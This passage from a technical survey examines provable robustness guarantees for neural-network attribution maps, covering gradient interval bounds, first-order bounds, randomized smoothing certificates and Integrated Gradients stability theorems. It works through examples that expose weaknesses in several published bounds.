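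The result is a lower and an upper limit for every score in the gradient map. Together, these limits form a box that contains every map an attacker could produce, which Wicker and colleagues call the reachable set of explanations. They then ask two questions about it, both using the mean squared difference between maps.

For an untargeted attack, which aims only to distort the map, the certificate depends on the point in the box farthest from the original map. In the two-neuron network, the original map is (3, 1), and the limits are 1 to 3 for the first score and 1 to 2 for the second. The farthest point is (1, 2), at a mean squared difference of 2.5. If the user tolerates differences of up to 2.5, the map is certified. An attacker can reach (1, 2), so the bound is exact here.

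For a targeted attack, which aims for a particular false map, the check finds the point in the box closest to the target. Suppose the attacker wants the map (1, 1), which would present the two inputs as equally important. The box contains that point, so the check fails at any tolerance. But the network only produces (3, 1) or (1, 2), and the closer of these is 0.5 from the target. The network is therefore safe at a tolerance of 0.4, but the check can't prove this because the box doesn't capture how the two scores change together.

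### Training a network so that the proof works

On ordinary networks these limits are nearly always too wide. Wicker and colleagues therefore add a training penalty equal to the sum of all the interval widths times an adjustable factor. If every width were zero, the gradient would be constant across the region, so the penalty pushes the network towards being linear around each training image. On a toy problem with two classes of points in a plane, a very strong penalty produced a classifier with one straight boundary.

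They tested small networks on six datasets: two financial datasets (Adult, on incomes, and German Credit), MNIST, and three sets of small medical images (DermaMNIST for skin conditions, PneumoniaMNIST for chest X-rays and BloodMNIST for blood cells). The networks had either two fully connected layers, or two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer.

On the financial data, an attacker tried to push a sensitive attribute, such as gender, into the explanation's top five features. On the images, the attacker tried to force the map into a small square near one corner. The training radius for the skin and chest images was 0.01 per pixel value, and the test radius was 0.025.

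On the financial data and the skin and chest images, only the networks trained with the penalty got useful certificates. The ordinary chest X-ray network resisted the attacks well but still could not be certified. On MNIST, at a smaller radius of 0.0125, a simpler penalty on the size of the gradient also produced some certificates, though fewer.

The loss in accuracy varied widely between datasets. On MNIST, test accuracy fell by about 2% for each increase of 0.01 in the training radius. It fell by 5% on the skin images and 3% on the chest X-rays. On the blood cells it fell by 20%, while the share of images with a certificate rose from 0% to 73%. Wicker and colleagues think better tuning could reduce that 20% loss, but a doctor is unlikely to accept a classifier that is wrong that much more often because its explanations are steady.

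Training for robust predictions also helps with explanations, though much less than training on the gradient intervals directly. On the chest X-rays, the average interval width was 10.2 for an ordinary network and 0.026 for one trained so that its predictions could be certified. Training on the gradient intervals made them about a hundred times narrower still.

For the fully connected MNIST networks, Wicker and colleagues certified that no input with pixel values between 0 and 1 moves the map into a corner. This means that the map would stay out of the corner even for an image whose important pixels were there.

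The method handles convolutional and fully connected layers but not pooling or batch normalisation, which most image classifiers use. Wicker and colleagues could not scale it to VGG-16, because the intervals became too loose.

### Bounds that hold only to first order

Wang and Kong (2023), in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, tried to avoid the looseness by using only derivatives at the original image. If g is the attribution map and H is its matrix of derivatives at that image, then an input change of Euclidean length ε changes the map by at most about ξε, where ξ is the largest factor by which H can stretch a vector. For a gradient map, H contains the logit's second derivatives. In a ReLU network these are zero almost everywhere, which would make the bound zero, so Wang and Kong replace the ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, and their bound applies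 to this modified network.

The theorem assumes that the map changes linearly throughout the region. Wang and Kong call this a weak assumption, because defences against attacks tend to smooth the network and the perturbations are small. But a certificate would have to prove this linearity. For example, a single softplus neuron can have slope 1/(1 + e^(−10x)), which rises from 0 to 1 around zero. At x = 0.5 the slope is 0.993 and its rate of change is 0.066, so for input changes up to 0.5, the first-order bound on the change in slope is 0.033. At x = 0 the slope is 0.5, so it has changed by 0.493, about fifteen times the bound.

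A sound version would use the largest rate of change anywhere in the region. Here that is 2.5, at zero, which gives a bound of 1.25. This bound is vacuous because the slope always stays between 0 and 1. A sharper softplus, closer to the ReLU, increases the bound in proportion to its sharpness.

Wang and Kong tested their bounds with over 10 million attacks and report in their abstract that the bounds work. But for Euclidean changes, up to 6.2% of the attacked Integrated Gradients maps lay outside the plain bound, depending on the model. The attack in those tests was also designed to change predictions, so an attack aimed at the maps might have exceeded the bound more often.

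No attacked map exceeded their second bound, which multiplies the first by a correction factor. They estimate the factor by taking a step of length ε in the worst direction according to the first-order formula and measuring the actual change. But the sign of that direction is arbitrary, and the estimate depends on it. In the softplus example, a step to x = 0 gives the full change of 0.493, while a step to x = 1 gives a change of only 0.007 and leaves the faulty bound unchanged.

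The separate bound for ℓ∞ changes also held in every test, but it is looser and rests on the same assumption. The numbers are a good estimate of how fragile a model's maps are, and they were useful at the time, but 10 million failed attacks don't prove that the bounds always hold.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, choose a better property to measure. Because people look at the few highest-scoring features, they use the gap between the score of a feature in the top k and the score of one outside it. Their measure, ranking thickness, averages that gap over nearby inputs and over the straight lines that lead to them. This average can be high even when an attacker can find a nearby input that reverses the ranking. In the two-neuron network, the gap between the two scores is 2 when the second neuron is on and −1 when it is off. If inputs are drawn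 uniformly from within 0.1 of the original in each coordinate, the thickness is about 1.97 out of a possible 2, even though the input (0.4, 0.9) reverses the ranking.

To avoid sampling, Chen and colleagues compute a lower bound on thickness by taking the gap at the original input and subtracting a term from the second derivatives there. In the two-neuron network those derivatives are zero, so the formula gives a lower bound of 2, slightly above the true thickness. Like Wang and Kong's, it is a first-order estimate. A further theorem gives an upper bound on the number of steps an attacker's algorithm needs before it either swaps two features or stops without success, but a guarantee of robustness would need a lower bound on the attacker's effort.

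The idea works rather well as a way of training networks. Chen and colleagues reward large gaps and penalise large second derivatives. This raised the top-50 overlap under an attack on the ranking from 59.0% to 85.7% on MNIST, and from 45.5% to 71.6% on a set of brain networks from patients with ADHD and from controls. The choice of attack mattered as much as the defence. An attack that maximised the squared distance between maps left 81.1% of the undefended model's top 50 in place on the brain networks, while one aimed at the ranking left 45.5%.

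### What has scaled since

A recent successor, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), certifies a property of attention in transformers, the networks behind language models, rather than a gradient. In a transformer, units called attention heads give each token (roughly, a word) a set of weights over the other tokens. The weights are positive and sum to 1. Researchers often use them to infer what a head does, such as finding an earlier copy of the same name. Zhang and colleagues ask whether the token with the largest weight stays the same when the numbers that represent the tokens change slightly.

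Their method tracks dependencies between values, which intervals discard. It describes the set of possible values with shared variables, so that quantities that rise and fall together can cancel, and it enforces the constraint that attention weights sum to 1. Suppose three weights have the limits 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.4. Taken separately, these limits allow the first two weights to tie at 0.5. But the lower limits already add up to 1, so the weights can only be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first exceeds the second by 0.2.

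In GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, they examined two attention heads that earlier research had labelled as detectors of repeated names. For changes of up to 0.0005, the certificate guaranteed that the top token would stay the same in all 60 test sentences for one head, and in only one sentence for the other. At 0.002, none of the four heads in the comparison could be certified.

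The first-layer guarantee is proven. For deeper layers, Zhang and colleagues replace the earlier layers with a linear approximation, estimate its maximum error from samples, and multiply that estimate by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They describe all their certificates as sound and report no counterexample in 450 tests, but a sampled maximum can miss the true one, so the deeper results are closer to Wang and Kong's. A proven bound on the error is available as a fallback, but on a small four-layer transformer it was at least 75 times as large as the sampled estimate, which suggests how much the deeper certificates would shrink if they relied on it.

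Attention weights, like class activation maps, come from the forward pass, so these results do not advance verification of the backward pass. Other recent work avoids bounding the backward pass. *Verified SHAP* (2026) gives provable bounds for Shapley values, which score a feature by the effect of including it. Anani and colleagues average the map over noisy copies of the image. Wicker and colleagues expected their own method to advance as verifiers improved. Verifiers now compete at certifying VGG-16's predictions, but no deterministic certificate for the gradient map of a network that size was found as of December 2026.

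## What does random smoothing prove for any attribution method?

Random smoothing proves that the average of an attribution map over many noisy copies of an image changes slowly as the image changes. The proof assumes only that the map's scores lie between 0 and 1. It doesn't need limits on the backward pass, so it applies to ImageNet classifiers of ordinary size.

Researchers first averaged attribution maps to make them look better. Gradient maps of photographs are speckled, and *SmoothGrad* (2017) reduced the speckle by averaging the maps over copies of each photograph with added Gaussian noise. The procedure also works with other gradient-based methods, including Integrated Gradients. A survey, *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), gives the usual noise level as 10–20% of the range of pixel values.

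### How far an average can move

Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, turned this averaging into a certificate. Let h(x) be the score of one pixel for the image x, and let its smoothed score be

$$\bar h(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[h(x+\varepsilon)], \qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each input value. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse. If x′ is an image at Euclidean distance ρ or less from x, then

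$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\bar h(x')) - \Phi^{-1}(\bar h(x))\right| \;\le\; \frac{\rho}{\sigma}.$$

To see why, suppose that the smoothed score at x is p, and ask how low it could be at x′. The noisy copies of x and x′ form two Gaussian clouds of equal width, with centres ρ apart. The function h gives each point a score of at most 1, and these scores average p over the first cloud. Their average over the second cloud is lowest when h places its score where the second cloud is thinnest relative to the first. That ratio depends only on position along the line through x and x′, and it decreases in the direction from x′ to x. The worst possible h is therefore 1 on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to that line and 0 on the other.

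In this worst case, the boundary lies at a distance tσ from x in the direction of x′, where t = Φ⁻¹(p). Since x′ is ρ closer to the boundary, the average at x′ is Φ(t − ρ/σ). No other h can give a lower value, and the mirror-image argument gives the upper limit Φ(t + ρ/σ).

Levine and colleagues derived this inequality from a lemma that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter had proved for classifiers. The lemma concerns yes-or-no outputs, so they replaced each score with a random output of 0 or 1, using the score as the probability of 1, which leaves the average unchanged. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) contains a separate proof, and *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) uses the same inequality to certify a network's internal features.

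In the two-neuron network from the earlier sections, the first input ranks top whenever 2x₁ − x₂ is positive. The boundary of this region is a straight line, which is the worst case for the theorem, and it lies 0.089 from the point (0.5, 0.8). With σ = 0.1, the first input ranks top in 81% of noisy copies. The theorem guarantees that this share stays above half for any change shorter than 0.089, the same radius that Lee and colleagues' formula gives for the original map. Smoothing therefore doesn't increase the guaranteed radius here. It helps in networks where the original map has many small jumps close to the input, because those jumps average out.

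### From one score to the top k

Comparing two pixels takes the theorem twice, since an attacker may lower one score while raising the other. Pixel i provably stays above pixel j if

$$\Phi^{-1}(\bar h_i) - \Phi^{-1}(\bar h_j) \;\ge\; \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}.$$

With σ = 0.15 and ρ = 0.03, the right-hand side is 0.4. For a smoothed score of 0.80, Φ⁻¹ is 0.84. Subtracting 0.4 gives 0.44, which corresponds to a score of 0.67, so a pixel at 0.80 stays above every pixel now below about 0.67. In the worst case, the higher score falls and the lower one rises until both reach 0.74. Near the ends of the scale a smaller gap is enough, so a pixel at 0.99 stays above every pixel now below 0.973.

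Levine and colleagues use such pairs to certify the top-k overlap. Suppose k = 10 and the 7th-highest pixel provably stays above the 13th. Then at least 7 of the original top 10 stay in the top 10. If fewer stayed, at least 4 pixels from position 11 or below would have entered the top 10, at least one of them from position 14 or below. The original top 7 all stay above that pixel, so they would also be in the new top 10, which is a contradiction. In general, an overlap of i is certified if the i-th highest pixel provably stays above the (2k − i)-th.

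### Why SmoothGrad itself got no certificate

Software has to estimate the average from a sample. For n scores, q samples and confidence p, Levine and colleagues bound the error of every estimate at once by

$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\!\big(2n/(1-p)\big)}{2q}}.$$

An ordinary colour image has n = 150,528 values. With 95% confidence and the 50 samples that the SmoothGrad paper suggests, c is 0.395. This error applies to both pixels, so certifying their order under even a tiny perturbation requires a gap of at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 8,192 samples, c falls to 0.031, and the pixel at 0.80 in the worked example stays above everything below about 0.60, instead of 0.67. With 50 samples, the same formula gives a threshold below zero, so it certifies nothing.

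For SmoothGrad, Levine and colleagues rescaled each gradient map so that its largest absolute value was 1, as the theorem requires, but the certificates were still vacuous even with 8,192 samples. For a variant that averages squared gradients, the best certified overlap was 0.00023.

This is probably because a few pixels have much larger gradients than the rest. When the scores are scaled so that the largest is 1, nearly all the others are close to zero, and so are their averages. If two pixels average 0.04 and 0.02, the gap is smaller than the sampling error, even if the first outranks the second in almost every noisy copy.

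Levine and colleagues solved this by sparsifying each noisy map before averaging, setting the top pixels to 1 and the rest to 0. A pixel's smoothed score is then the share of noisy copies in which it ranks near the top, and the two pixels above might score 0.9 and 0.1. Results from a softer version support this explanation. Setting the low scores to zero while leaving the high ones on their original scale gave nearly vacuous certificates. Also capping the top 1% of scores at 1 made the certificates almost as good as with full sparsification.

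Sparsified scores also have a fixed total, which makes it possible to calculate a guarantee before seeing any image. Suppose each noisy map marks its top 10% of pixels, and one pixel is marked in at least half of the maps. Ignoring sampling error, its smoothed score is at least 0.5, and the theorem guarantees that it stays above every pixel now below 0.34 (with σ and ρ as before). The scores average 0.1, so at most 29% of pixels can be above 0.34, and the marked pixel must stay in the top 29%.

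Levine and colleagues tested the certificates on 64 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50, with ρ = 0.03 and k equal to 20% of the input values. They also attacked the maps directly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The softer sparsified version resisted attacks much better than SmoothGrad, but no better than the squared-gradient variant, whose certificates on ImageNet were negligible. Evidently, two maps can be about equally stable even though one is much harder to certify.

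### Bounding the whole map at once

Levine and colleagues' condition treats each pair of pixels as if an attacker could use the whole perturbation on it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy*, instead bound how much the map can change as a whole. They give higher-ranked pixels higher scores, make the scores add up to 1, and average them over noisy copies of the input. Each pixel's average score can then be read as a probability.

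The bound then follows in two steps. The Rényi divergence measures how different two probability distributions are, and it has an adjustable order α > 1. Shifting Gaussian noise by a distance L produces a divergence of αL²/2σ², and nothing computed from the noisy image can have a larger one. So the lottery at the perturbed image is at most that far from the lottery at the original. Liu and colleagues then calculate the smallest divergence, ε(α), that would change a given share of the top k. The map is safe up to

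$$L = \sigma\,\sup_{\alpha>1}\sqrt{2\,\varepsilon(\alpha)/\alpha}.$$

Liu and colleagues describe their Rényi bound as tighter than Levine and colleagues' bound, but the comparison they plot is for ℓ∞ changes. For Euclidean changes, neither bound is always tighter. Suppose 1,000 pixels have a sparsified score of 0.8, another 1,000 have 0.2, and k is 1,000. Levine and colleagues' condition guarantees that the entire top k stays in place up to 0.84σ. The Rényi bound guarantees that half of it stays up to 0.46σ, and that all of it stays only up to 0.02σ. The Rényi bound does better when the scores are low and the user tolerates many replacements. If the scores are instead 0.10 and 0.05, with all other pixels at zero, it guarantees half of the top k up to about 0.24σ, compared with 0.18σ for Levine and colleagues' condition.

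The ℓ∞ bound has a more serious problem. Its proof calculates the divergence for a single input value and applies the result to a whole image, but divergences add up over input values, so changing all n values by the same amount produces a total n times as large.

A contrived attribution method shows that the bound itself fails. Suppose the method ranks the left half of an image first if the average input value is above 0.5, and the right half first otherwise. Noise with σ = 0.1 on each of 150,528 values typically changes their average by only about 0.00026. If an image has an average of 0.505, the method therefore ranks the left half first in practically every noisy copy. Lowering each value by 0.01 brings the average to 0.495, and the method then ranks the right half first in practically every copy. None of the original top half of the pixels remain in the top half. Yet the published formula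 guarantees that more than 80% of them do, if the scoring gives equal weight to the top half and none to the rest.

The failure fits what others had proved for classifiers. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) shows that the largest ℓ∞ radius that smoothing can certify shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n for a broad class of noise distributions, including the family that Liu and colleagues use. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that any noise strong enough to protect every classifier against a fixed ℓ∞ change must drown out the image as images get larger. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) reaches a similar limit for every scheme that uses only the class probabilities. Since any two-class classifier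 can be turned into an attribution method like the contrived one above, these limits also apply to any certificate that covers all attribution methods.

Liu and colleagues' experiments could not have revealed the error. They used VGG-16 on VOC2007 photographs and attacked the plain gradient map with changes of 8/256 per pixel value, then tested their own map on the same altered images. An attack designed for their map would have been a harder test. Their method did need fewer samples in practice. With 15 noisy copies, 61% of its top k stayed in the top k, compared with 48% for Levine and colleagues' sparsified map. With 30 copies, the figures were 66% and 57%.

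### Certifying each pixel or abstaining

A top-k overlap of 70% doesn't identify the pixels that overlap. To identify them, Anani and colleagues borrowed a method from image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, for example as road or pedestrian. A sparsified map is also a segmentation, with the labels "important" and "unimportant".

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, had found that certifying all pixels jointly fails if a single one is unstable. Their solution was to abstain on the unstable pixels. A pixel gets a label only if it receives that label in more than a share τ of noisy copies, where τ is at least one half. The certified radius is then the same for every labelled pixel:

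$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau).$$

This follows from the theorem above. If the share exceeds τ, then Φ⁻¹ of the share exceeds Φ⁻¹(τ). A change of length R lowers Φ⁻¹ of the share by at most R/σ = Φ⁻¹(τ), so that value stays above zero and the share stays above one half. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.15 × 0.674, or about 0.10.

Both papers state the theorem as if a certified pixel always had the same label at the perturbed image. The proof shows only that the label's share of copies stays above one half, while a label requires a share above τ. A pixel certified as important therefore can't become unimportant within the radius, but it can lose its label. For example, a pixel that is important in 78% of copies gets a certificate at these settings, but its share could fall to 54% at the edge of the radius, where the procedure would abstain on it.

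Because the share is estimated from a limited number of copies, the observed agreement must be well above 75%. Fischer and colleagues test whether each pixel's observed count could have come from a true share of τ or less, and they correct for the number of tests so that all labels hold at once with a stated confidence. Anani and colleagues used 100 copies and a confidence of 99.9%. The simplest correction divides the allowed error of 0.1% equally among the 50,176 pixels, so a pixel must get the same label in at least 96 of the 100 copies. With 1,000 copies, about 82% would be enough.

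The same arithmetic explains a result in their appendix. At τ = 0.95 the radius would be 0.25, but they certified practically no pixels for any method. Even a pixel that gets the same label in all 100 copies can't be certified, because a true share of 0.95 would produce that outcome 0.6% of the time.

### Results for twelve methods

Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods, not including DeepLIFT, on five ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-18, ResNet-152, a wide ResNet-50, VGG-11 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They used 100 images that ResNet-18 and VGG-11 had classified with high confidence. They computed each map both at the input, with one score per pixel, and at the network's final spatial layer, with a coarse grid of scores enlarged to the size of the image.

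Their main measure is the share of pixels that get a certified label. They also checked localisation by placing four images of different classes in a two-by-two grid and measuring what share of the pixels certified as important for one class lay in that class's image. A method that chose pixels at random would score about a quarter.

| Method | At the input | At the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | Highest share certified, localises well | High share certified, localises well |
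| LRP | Second-highest share, localises well | Localises well |
| Integrated Gradients, input × gradient | Almost nothing certified | More certified, localise well |
| Gradient, guided backpropagation | Almost nothing certified | Nearly everything certified, localise at chance |
| CAM, Grad-CAM | Little certified, localise worse than chance | High share certified, best localisation |
| Grad-CAM++, Layer-CAM | Little certified, localise worse than chance | Highest shares in the CAM family, but below chance at larger radii |
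| Ablation-CAM | Little certified, localises worse than chance | High share certified, but below chance at larger radii |
| Occlusion | Less certified than RISE | High share certified, localises well |

These results are mainly for ResNet-18. RISE hides random parts of the image and records how the class score responds, while Occlusion slides a mask across it. LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) passes the output back through the layers under rules that preserve its total. RISE and LRP also did well when Anani and colleagues deleted the certified pixels, with the network's confidence falling sharply after the first step.

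Integrated Gradients fails at the input plausibly because its scores include the difference between the image and the baseline as a factor, so the noise enters each score directly as well as through the gradient. Anani and colleagues give this reason for input × gradient too. The few pixels certified as important for Integrated Gradients tended to lie in the correct image.

Plain gradients at the final layer are stable but uninformative. Their maps are almost constant and grid-like, which Anani and colleagues attribute to max-pooling. In ResNet-18 the cause may be simpler. The network ends in average pooling and one linear layer, so the derivative of a logit with respect to the last feature maps is the same at every position and for every image, with or without noise. In one set of examples, the smoothing procedure certified every pixel as unimportant.

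The share of certified pixels can also mislead when the sparsified map keeps only a few pixels. Suppose a method ranks pixels at random and the map keeps the top 5%. Each pixel is unimportant in 95% of copies, so about 44% of pixels would pass the 96-of-100 test, and all would pass with enough samples. At a 50% cut-off, practically none would pass. Anani and colleagues found that lowering the cut-off moved certificates from important to unimportant pixels, so the number of pixels certified as important is more useful at small cut-offs.

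On the vision transformer, RISE performed about as well as on the convolutional networks, but the CAM family did much worse, even at the final layer. Anani and colleagues left LRP and CAM itself out of that test because they had no direct way to extend either method to transformers.

### What a radius of 0.10 protects

Anani and colleagues don't state the scale of their pixel values. If the values run from 0 to 1, a Euclidean change of 0.10, the full radius, moves each of the image's 150,528 values by 0.00026 when spread evenly. That is about a fifteenth of one 8-bit brightness step. Changing 650 of the values (0.4%) by one full step would also stay within the radius. Repetto and colleagues' attack could reach a length of 3.04, about thirty times the radius.

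Larger radii need more noise or a higher τ. Anani and colleagues also tried radii of 0.17 and 0.22 by raising σ, and most methods certified fewer pixels because the noise disturbed the maps. For predictions, a denoiser can reduce the effect of the noise. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes placing one, typically a diffusion model, in front of a classifier, so that a pretrained model can be certified unchanged. The theorem would also allow a denoiser in front of an attribution method, though the resulting map would explain the denoiser and the classifier together.

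Smoothing can also require a lot of computation. RISE uses 6,000 random masks for each map, so 100 noisy copies take 600,000 runs of the classifier per image. The 8,192 samples that Levine and colleagues used would take 49 million runs.

The certificate holds, with the stated confidence, for the smoothed, sparsified map. It doesn't constrain the original map, because the average is over infinitely many noisy copies and the image itself has no weight in it. A pixel could rank last in the original map and still be certified as important, so software that computes a certificate has to display the smoothed map.

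Sparsifying also discards the size of the scores, so two pixels certified as important may differ a hundredfold in the original map. The average mixes explanations of different classes if the method always explains the class with the highest logit and noise changes that class in some copies. Fixing the class beforehand avoids this, but the prediction then needs its own certificate. Smoothing can provide one from the same noisy copies, but it certifies the class that the network predicts most often under noise, which may differ from its prediction on the clean image.

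## What has been proven for Integrated Gradients?

Researchers have proved when the original Integrated Gradients map changes gradually with the image, and how fast it can change on networks with smooth activations. For ReLU networks, a search found no published certificate for the original map as of December 2026, although gradient intervals would give one on small networks. Wang and Kong published a theorem in 2024 for a smoothed version of the map, but it is false as stated, and a network with a single input gives a counterexample.

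### The path integral and completeness

Integrated Gradients gives input i the score

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)\,dt,$$

where x′ is the baseline and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. Software replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of points. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, give 20 to 300 as the recommended number.

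The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Along the path, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum over i of (x_i − x′_i) times the i-th partial derivative of f. Integrating this rate from t = 0 to t = 1 gives the whole change in the output. The two-neuron network from the earlier sections is f = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂). With a black baseline of (0, 0), the input (0.5, 0.8) gets the map (1.5, 0.8), whose scores add up to the logit, 2.3.

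Completeness limits how stable a map can be. If two inputs x and x̃ share a baseline, f(x′) cancels, so the totals of their maps differ by exactly f(x) − f(x̃). A sum of differences can't exceed the sum of their absolute values, so

$$\sum_i \big|\mathrm{IG}_i(x) - \mathrm{IG}_i(\tilde x)\big| \;\ge\; |f(x) - f(\tilde x)|.$$

A flipped prediction must change the class activation maps, and *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* extends this result to any method whose scores add up to an increasing function of the logit, such as Integrated Gradients. A strong enough certificate for the Integrated Gradients maps of the predicted class and its competing classes would therefore also certify the prediction, whereas a certificate for gradient maps would not.

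The reverse inequality doesn't hold. Moving the input of the two-neuron network to (0.4, 0.9) lowers the logit by only 0.1 but changes the map from (1.5, 0.8) to (0.4, 1.8), a total absolute change of 2.1.

### When averaging fails to remove the jumps

Averaging gradients along a path should make an attribution map more stable, because the path usually crosses many linear pieces of the network and a small shift changes only the length of the path within each piece. This reasoning fails when the path runs alongside a border between pieces instead of crossing it.

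Let f(a, b) = max(a, b), with the baseline (0, 0). Along the straight path from the baseline to (1.01, 1.00), a is always larger than b, so the gradient is (1, 0) and the map is (1.01, 0). Along the path to (1.00, 1.01), b is always larger, so the map is (0, 1.01). The output is 1.01 in both cases. Changing each coordinate by 0.005 can turn (1.01, 1.00) into a tie, and any larger change can reverse the ranking, so the true safe radius is 0.005 and no proof technique can certify more. Closer to the tie, the radius shrinks towards zero, while the jump in the map stays about as large as the output.

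Lundstrom and colleagues use a similar function, the absolute difference between two inputs, which a small ReLU network can compute exactly. Near the point (1, 1) the output is almost zero, but the scores are close to −1 and 1, and an arbitrarily small change to the input can swap their signs. Completeness doesn't prevent this, because the two scores nearly cancel.

Moving the baseline can remove the jump. With the baseline (0, 0.5), the map of the maximum is (0.02, 0.49) at (1.01, 1.00) and (0, 0.51) at (1.00, 1.01). Here b starts ahead, and a overtakes it just before the end of the path or not at all. In general, the map is continuous at an image if the borders between linear pieces take up none of the path's length. Almost every point on such a path lies inside a piece, so a small enough perturbation leaves its gradient unchanged. The share of the path where the gradient does change shrinks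 to zero with the perturbation. (Lundstrom and colleagues need the same condition for a different result, about which attribution methods satisfy a set of axioms that includes completeness.)

Continuity alone is a weak guarantee. With the baseline (0, 0.01), the map no longer jumps, but the score of a is about 0.5 at (1.01, 1.00) and 0 at (1.00, 1.01). A change of 0.01 in each input therefore moves the score by about 50 times as much.

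Networks without added constants are the worst case for a black baseline. Every neuron's input at the point tx is then exactly t times its input at x, so no neuron switches anywhere along the path. The gradient is the same at every point, and

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

This is the input × gradient method, since the averaging has no effect. It jumps wherever the gradient does, unless the input value is zero.

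Lee and colleagues' radius, within which no neuron switches, gives a certificate for this case. In the two-neuron network, the gradient stays at (3, 1) as long as each input changes by at most 0.066. The score of x₁ then stays between 1.30 and 1.70 and that of x₂ between 0.73 and 0.87, so x₁ provably remains first. On ordinary networks, though, this radius is usually tiny.

### Networks with smooth activations

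If the gradient itself changes at a limited rate, so does the map. Let M be the largest absolute value of the i-th derivative, and let L be the largest rate at which the gradient can change. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that the i-th score changes by at most

$$\Big(M + \frac{|b_i - a_i|}{2}\,L\Big)\,\lVert x - \tilde x\rVert,$$

where a_i and b_i are the smallest and largest values that the input can take. The term M covers the change in the factor x_i − x′_i. The other term covers the change in the average gradient, and the ½ appears because a perturbation δ of the image moves the path point at fraction t by only tδ. On average, the path moves half as far as the image.

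The softplus neuron from the discussion of first-order bounds has a slope of at most 1, and that slope changes at a rate of at most L = 2.5. For inputs between 0 and 1, the theorem bounds the change in its score by 2.25 per unit change in input. The true limit is 1, because with one input the score is just f(x) − f(x′). The bound is therefore sound and not very loose here, but L is infinite for a ReLU, so the theorem gives no finite bound in that case.

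Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive a bound of the same form for the whole map, but only for a model with a single neuron, f(x) = H(w·x):

$$\lVert \Delta\mathrm{IG}\rVert \le \Big(\sup|H'|\,\lVert w\rVert + \tfrac12 \sup|H''|\,\lVert w\rVert^2\,\lVert x - x'\rVert\Big)\lVert \tilde x - x\rVert.$$

The distance to the baseline is large for images, though they describe the dependence on it as benign. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a uniform mid-grey colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is at Euclidean distance 194 from a black one. The method multiplies the average gradient by x − x′ entry by entry, so the largest single difference, here 0.5, can replace the length of the whole vector. With that change, the argument also works for any network with a smooth gradient, and the factor in front of ‖x̃ − x‖ becomes the largest derivative plus L/2 times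 the largest single difference.

Bhusal and colleagues use their bound to motivate a training method but do not compute it for a deep network. They trained classifiers on attacked images and measured how much the Integrated Gradients map changed relative to the change in the logits, where lower is better. This training raised the value on all three datasets, from 7.26 to 9.19 on small pictures of clothing, from 4.25 to 4.48 on CIFAR-10, and from 5.56 to 5.60 on a subset of ImageNet. Blurring the feature maps inside the network reversed part of the increase, giving 8.56, 4.36 and 5.57.

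### A variant with a stability theorem

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, change the attribution method itself. At each step along the path, their method (ERIG) divides the change in the output among the pixels. Pixel i receives the share

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)},$$

where g is the gradient at that point. A large temperature τ makes the shares nearly equal, and Myana and colleagues recommend τ = 3. The shares add up to 1, so completeness still holds.

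They prove that a perturbation η changes the map by at most

$$\Big(L_f + \tfrac12 L_g|\Gamma| + \frac{L_f^2 L_g|\Gamma|}{2\tau}\Big)\lVert\eta\rVert,$$

where L_f limits how fast the output changes, L_g limits how fast the gradient changes, and |Γ| is the length of the path. Their proof is accurate only to first order, because it sets aside terms in the square of η. The bound nevertheless holds exactly. Writing the new product of share and output change, minus the old one, as w̃(ḟ̃ − ḟ) + (w̃ − w)ḟ leaves no cross term, and the difference of two squared gradients factors into (g̃ − g)(g̃ + g), whose second factor is at most 2L_f.

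Myana and colleagues give a stability bound, but it doesn't certify any map yet because they compute neither L_f nor L_g, which they describe as generally intractable for deep networks. They suggest building networks so that L_f is at most 1, but this does not by itself limit L_g.

The theorem also doesn't show that ERIG is more stable than Integrated Gradients. For Integrated Gradients, the bound above is at most L_f + ½L_g times the largest single difference between image and baseline. That is never larger than the bound for ERIG, which contains the path length (194 in the grey-image example).

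For ReLU networks L_g is infinite, so Myana and colleagues apply the theorem to a copy of the network averaged over Gaussian noise. This copy can be arbitrarily close to the original, but its L_g grows as it gets closer, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the original network, where ERIG is still discontinuous. For the maximum of two inputs with τ = 3, the ERIG map is (0.59, 0.42) at (1.01, 1.00) and (0.42, 0.59) at (1.00, 1.01). Each score now jumps by 0.17 instead of 1.01, but the ranking still reverses.

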